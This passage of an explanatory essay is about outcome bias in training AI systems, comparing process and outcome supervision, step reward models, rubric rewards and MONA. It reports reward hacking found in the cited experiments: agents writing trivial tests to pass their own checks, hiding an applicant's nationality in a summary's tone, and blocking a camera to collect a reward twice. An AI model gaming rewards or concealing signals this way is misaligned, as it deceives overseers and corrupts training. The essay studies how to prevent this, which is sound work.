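The −0.40 is the value of the checker's repairs to the careless draft. If the checker could bring careless drafts up to 90%, the total effect would be zero and ordinary credit would be the same for both drafts. The split would be −0.70 and +0.70, which would still show that the careless draft relies on the checker.

Triantafyllou and colleagues designed the method to explain past decisions, and using it in training would raise several problems. One is that the measured effect depends on which action the trainer starts from. If the trainer starts from a careful draft and replaces it with a careless one, the measured effect through the checker would be about zero, because repairs add nothing to a draft that doesn't need them.

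The trainer also has to know what would have happened without the repairs, and past runs may not show this. If the checker repairs every careless draft and no careful ones, COSAC's regression can still recover the writer's total credit, but it can't split that credit between the draft and the repair. Triantafyllou and colleagues fill such gaps with assumptions about how chance would have affected alternative versions of a run. In a test where they knew the true answer, an error in one of these assumptions could make the estimates much less accurate.

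Even dividing the team's reward perfectly among the agents would not reveal the grader's errors. A trainer could treat the grader as one more agent, but every reward depends on the grader's verdict, whether that verdict is right or wrong. Someone still has to examine the work to find the wrong verdicts.

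## Does judging the process solve the problem?

Judging the process solves part of the problem. A judge who rates a decision without knowing the result can't give it credit for a lucky break or for a grader's mistake about the final product, but can still misjudge the decision itself. Many automatic judges of reasoning learn from final results, so they may rate a wrong step highly because later steps usually correct it.

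### The argument for judging steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, argue that developers should supervise process instead of outcomes where they can. They write that the main alternative to judging a system by how well it works in practice is to ask whether it is built in a way that makes sense. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched a series of similar telescopes succeed.

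Proponents of judging the process give two reasons. Some important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, produce no results in time to learn from. And a capable system trained on results will eventually have an incentive to manipulate whatever measures those results.

One of their examples, an AI business adviser, involves something close to outcome bias. If developers train it on business returns, it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. They could instead train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools, considers good in advance. A mixed version would use predicted returns only to choose among options that look about equally good.

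Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that developers face pressure to train on outcomes instead. Training a whole system on a single measure can almost always improve its score on that measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already replaced ones built from meaningful parts.

Someone judging a language model's process usually reads the reasoning that the model wrote down, but *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) points out that nobody can verify that this reasoning was necessary for the answer. A model could find the answer some other way and write a plausible explanation to go with it.

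### Early experiments with school and competition maths

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on school-level problems. One version of a 70-billion-parameter model learned to imitate complete human solutions. Another was given five worked examples and then learned from its own attempts that reached the right answer. With a majority vote over 96 attempts, 22.3% of final answers were wrong after training on full solutions and 23.5% after training on answers alone.

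The reasoning differed more. Among solutions with right answers, human raters found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of those from the model that imitated people and 19.8% of those from the model trained on answers. One flawed solution gets the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". These rates are rough, since counting only mistakes that both raters marked gives 4.8% and 7.9%, while including those that either rater marked gives 18.0% and 31.7%.

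But a reward model can also learn to check reasoning from results alone. Uesato and colleagues trained one only on whether each solution ended in the right answer. Its predictions matched human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a valid step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Training with this reward model, instead of rewarding right answers directly, cut the share of right answers with flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%.

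They warn that this may be specific to maths, where wrong reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and collected 800,000 human labels of individual steps. They trained one reward model on the steps and another on final answers, and had each pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions to a problem. The step-trained model picked a right answer for 78.2% of problems and the answer-trained model for 72.4%. The step-trained model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so three steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would give 0.41.

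Safer training methods often make a model less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reports a "negative alignment tax", because process supervision, the safer method, also performed better. It adds that nobody knew how far this result would extend beyond maths. The reward models only chose among finished solutions, so the test doesn't show what a policy would learn from their scores.

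Human step labels did not become the usual training signal. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards from verifiers as the standard approach, even for models that handle images as well as text. Developers who still judge steps mostly use automatic labels or a language model, often alongside a verifier. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against making step scores the main reward, because policies learn to exploit the scorer's flaws.

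### How later repairs get into a step's label

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. To train one, developers need many solutions with a label on every step. *MM-PRM* (2025) lists three sources of labels: human experts, random continuations and tree search, which explores continuations more selectively.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) showed how to label a step in a solution by having a model generate several random continuations from that step and checking how often they reach the right answer. Training with a reward model built from these labels raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on school math problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems.

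Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight continuations per step. A soft label is the share that reach the right answer. A hard label is "correct" if any of the eight does. If each continuation has a chance $q$ of reaching the right answer, a step gets the hard label "correct" with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^8$$

Suppose a solution drops a minus sign in its third step. From there, the model still reaches the right answer 20% of the time, because it notices the error or makes a second one that cancels it. The step's hard label is then "correct" with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83. The table compares this step with two others:

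| Step | Chance that a continuation succeeds | Average soft label | Chance of the hard label "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but easy to repair | 60% | 0.6 | 99.9% |
| Wrong, and hard to repair | 20% | 0.2 | 83% |
| Sound, on a very hard problem | 10% | 0.1 | 57% |

Both wrong steps get better labels than the sound one. The writer's careless drafts succeed 60% of the time because of the checker, so they would get as good a label as the step in the top row.

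More continuations wouldn't help. With 32, the step with the missing minus sign would get the hard label "correct" 99.9% of the time. The soft label would usually be closer to 0.2, but it measures how often the model goes on to reach the right answer, which is weak evidence of whether the step is valid. A better model would repair more mistakes, so more wrong steps would be labeled correct.

Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between a process reward model, which should assess whether the current step is correct, and a value model, which estimates the chance of eventual success. C3, the method that reruns a team from an earlier message, is designed to estimate eventual success, because it measures how much the message helped the team. The problem is using that estimate to judge the reasoning.

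Some definitions of a correct step hide the difference between sound reasoning and a right answer. A proof in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) counts a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it. Under this definition, any solution with an incorrect step must end in a wrong answer, which rules out flawed positives, solutions that reach the right answer despite an incorrect step.

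A step can be labeled without using what happens later. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses formal chains of reasoning, in which each step lists its supporting facts and the rule it applies. Each step is labeled by whether it is valid given the steps before it. This works well where explicit rules determine what is valid, but such rules cover little of what agents do. Labels based on what happens in eight continuations are still a standard comparison, as in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026).

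### Step scorers that judge the answer

Zhang and colleagues trained scorers on labels from different sources and gave them two tests. In the first, the scorers had to find the first wrong step in a solution, if there was one. The F1 score for this test combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. In the second, the scorers had to pick the best of eight solutions, and succeeded if the chosen answer was right.

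| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding the first wrong step (F1) | Right answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human raters | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The scorers rank in opposite orders on the two tests. A developer who chose a scorer by the answers it picks would choose the one that is worst at finding mistakes, which is outcome bias in the choice of a judge. The differences in the last column are small, and a simple majority vote beat all three scorers with 66.2%. But a scorer that correctly marks down a flawed positive gains nothing on the answer-picking test, and its result gets worse if it then picks a wrong answer.

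Tuning scorers on this test may shift them toward judging the final answer rather than the steps. Four publicly available scorers gave their lowest step score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Since the lowest score largely determines a solution's total, the final answer often decided the ranking. A wrong answer is also a wrong step, so this pattern doesn't prove that the scorers are faulty.

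Solutions that reach the right answer despite known errors provide stronger evidence. On average, a scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's labels caught only 3.8% of these errors, while one trained on human labels caught 38.2%. Other language-model judges also sometimes overlook nonsensical reasoning behind a right answer.

Zhang and colleagues improved their scorer by combining two imperfect sources of error labels. They kept a solution for training only if the label from continuations and the label from a language-model judge put the first error in the same place, which left about 40% of an initial set of 860,000. A scorer trained on a larger set filtered in this way reached an F1 of 73.5, compared with 56.5 for one trained on human labels, and beat the majority vote at picking answers. But o1-mini, a general reasoning model that they asked to check the steps, scored 87.9. Capable judges may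 therefore reduce the need for labels from continuations.

### Rubrics against unexplained leaps

A judge can also score a whole solution against a list of what sound reasoning on that problem requires. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to reduce "miracle steps", where a solution jumps to the right answer without a valid derivation.

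Memorization may explain many of these miracle steps. When the researchers made a model answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flawed positives. An outcome reward gives the same credit to a remembered answer as to a derived one.

Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem, with requirements such as checking that a formula applies before using it. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubric. This score replaced the outcome reward in training another 4-billion-parameter model. The table compares the errors behind its right answers with those of a model trained on outcomes:

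| Error behind a right answer | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Applying a rule without checking its conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Mistake that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%, but harmless mistakes rose by 76%. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer, more detailed solutions, which leave more room for small slips. That is plausible, and a slip in a real derivation is probably less worrying than a missing one. Such slips would matter more if someone reused the intermediate steps.

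The headline improvement is harder to interpret. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the share of problems from a 2024 competition that the model solved soundly at least once rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini judged which solutions were sound, and with so many attempts even an accurate judge will pass some flawed ones. If a problem had 50 flawed solutions with right answers and the judge missed 2% of them, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Gemini had also written the rubrics and supplied scores for training the small judge, although human experts checked for bias toward the rubric-trained model and found none.

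Of the solutions the small judge gave full marks, 17.6% were still flawed positives. The judge also stayed fixed during training, so the policy might have learned to exploit its errors in a longer run.

### Rewarding a forecast instead of the future

Feedback on every step doesn't stop an agent from using one step to make later rewards easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward plus the rewards that follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the later rewards. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it trains the agent to choose the action $a$ in situation $s$ that maximises

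$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. What actually happens later has no effect on the score for this step.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. It earned one reward for writing correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and another for passing its own tests. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, but the program passes only half of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA judges the tests only by their own reward, which is 0.9 either way, so the model has no reason to prefer trivial ones.

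The real agents behaved as this example suggests. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but with ordinary training the model learned to write trivial tests, earned high rewards and did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from its own summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English teacher with identical finances. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

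In a simpler experiment, an agent on a grid earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. With a long planning horizon, it learned to obstruct a camera's view with one block so it could earn the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in a single block as intended.

Forecasts remove the effect of luck in a particular run, but not necessarily the effect of a teammate's repairs. An overseer who knows the checker well would expect its usual repairs when forecasting how a careless draft will do. To exclude those repairs, the developer would have to ask her how the draft would do without the checker.

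The overseer must also avoid basing her forecast on results. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen model made the loan decision from the agent's summary. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, because the frozen model responded to the hints. Math-Shepherd's labels also rely on continuations, and Farquhar and colleagues rule out such labels for MONA. Even a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, could cause trouble, because traders might notice the hidden hint and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the trick without knowing about it.

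MONA's main drawback is that it discourages good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played what is now known as "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a poor forecast. MONA also can't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing a program that lists the expected test outputs. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

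### What results can teach

Move 37 also supports outcome rewards. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling strategy that keeps beating strong opponents is good. When the measure of success is faulty, a baffling strategy may score well by exploiting the fault, and an overseer may not be able to tell whether the strategy is actually good.

Judging results also takes less expert work than judging the process. Uesato and colleagues point out that a developer can measure a computer chip's area and power use, whereas judging each decision in its layout takes detailed expertise. In their experiment, learning from answers needed at most four tokens of human labels per problem, while learning from full solutions needed hundreds. They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

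One might expect a single number at the end of a run to be a very poor guide to its individual steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it needn't be. Their method takes past runs of $H$ steps, each with a total reward $R$, and looks for step rewards that add up to the totals as closely as possible:

$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{runs}} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

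The trainer then uses $\hat{r}$ as if someone had scored every step. With $N$ runs, the error in predicting a policy's total reward grows at most roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3\,C}{N}}$$

leaving out a term for how many reward functions the trainer considers. The coverage number $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the old runs did.

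The old runs don't need to contain every sequence of actions. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, earlier choices don't affect later situations, and the agent chose at random in the old runs. Any particular sequence appears about once in 1,024 runs, but each option appears in about half of them, so $C$ is at most 2.

The proof requires several assumptions:

- The trainer learns from runs that somebody has already collected under one policy.
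- Those runs cover the situations and actions that the new policy will encounter.
- The total reward is exactly the sum of fixed rewards for the steps.
- The true step rewards are among the functions that the trainer considers.

The guarantee also weakens as runs get longer. By the formula, doubling the number of steps could require eight times as many runs. For language models that choose one token at a time, the situation includes all the text so far, so different runs rarely reach the same situation. Discussing a related training method, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering situations then becomes about as demanding as covering whole sequences. In the ten-step example, $C$ would be 1,024.

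The assumption about sums matters most for outcome bias. If a human rater marks a step as invalid but the verifier gives full reward for the right answer, the two kinds of feedback define different goals. The theorem compares how much data it takes to learn the *same* goal from each kind, so it gives no reason to expect an outcome reward to discourage flawed positives.

Jia and colleagues also show which step rewards a trainer can safely build from continuations. Suppose an agent first chooses between a safe step, which leads to success 80% of the time whatever follows, and a bold step. After the bold step, one next move always succeeds and another always fails. If the agent currently chooses at random, continuations succeed 50% of the time after the bold step and 65% of the time from the start. A trainer could reward each step with the success rate after it or with the change in the success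 rate:

| Plan | True chance of success | Sum of success rates | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe step, then anything | 80% | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 |
| Bold step, then the right move | 100% | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 |

Adding up the success rates at each step can favour a worse plan, because a promising position earns credit again at every step. The changes in success rate from one step to the next are advantages, and adding those up always favours the best plan. Soft labels estimated from continuations are success rates, so a trainer shouldn't simply add them up as rewards.

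### Three ways to use a judge

A trainer can have a judge rate the decision without seeing the result, use both the judgement and the result, or use results only to train the judge. To compare them, take the reviewer from earlier, who classifies the writer's drafts correctly 80% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to luck. Half of the drafts are careful, and the trainer pays a reward of 1 under one of these rules:

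| Reward given when | Careful drafts rewarded | Careless drafts rewarded | Careless share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team succeeds | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| The reviewer approves without seeing the result | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| The reviewer approves and the team succeeds | 72% | 12% | 14% |

Judging without the result prevents outcome bias, and hiding the result also worked best in the experiments with human judges. The checker in *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) does this automatically, validating arithmetic and the sources of citations without access to the right answer. But the judge can still make mistakes. She may reject good methods that she doesn't understand, and if she reliably overlooks one kind of flaw, the policy can learn to produce it. She also lacks the evidence that a result could provide about the drafts she misclassifies.

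Requiring both approval and success filters out more careless drafts than approval alone, even if the reviewer is faulty. If the reviewer passed 95% of careless drafts and 90% of careful ones, the combined rule would still reward 72% of careful drafts and only 19% of careless ones. However, because bad luck still counts, 28% of careful drafts would go unrewarded, compared with 10% if the reviewer judged alone.

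This rule also assumes that the reviewer decides before she learns the result. If she sees the result first, outcome bias can return. Many real judges know something about the answer. Uesato and colleagues showed their raters a reference solution, and *AgentV-RL* (2026) uses one judge that works forward through a solution and another that works backward from its conclusion.

Lu and colleagues give their judge a full reference solution so that it can reject right answers reached through poor reasoning. Their 8-billion-parameter model then performed about as well as a 32-billion-parameter one, although they also let it retry failed problems with a report of its mistakes. A reference solution might also lead a judge to reject a sound solution that takes a different route.

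Using results only to train the judge keeps a run's own luck from affecting its score. *AutoPSV* (2024) first trains a judge to predict whether the final answer will be right, then labels a step as an error if the judge's confidence falls too far after it. A judge trained on many of the writer's runs would give a careless draft about 0.6 whether or not the checker happened to correct it.

The judge still learns any systematic patterns in the results, including those caused by the checker's habits, opponents' usual mistakes and the grader's consistent errors. With the faulty grader, it would learn to score careless drafts at 0.95 and careful ones at 0.9, and nobody would see a lucky result that might reveal the error. The judge can also become outdated. If the checker improved until careless drafts succeeded 90% of the time, the old judge would still score careful drafts higher, while a judge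 retrained on the new results would score both the same.
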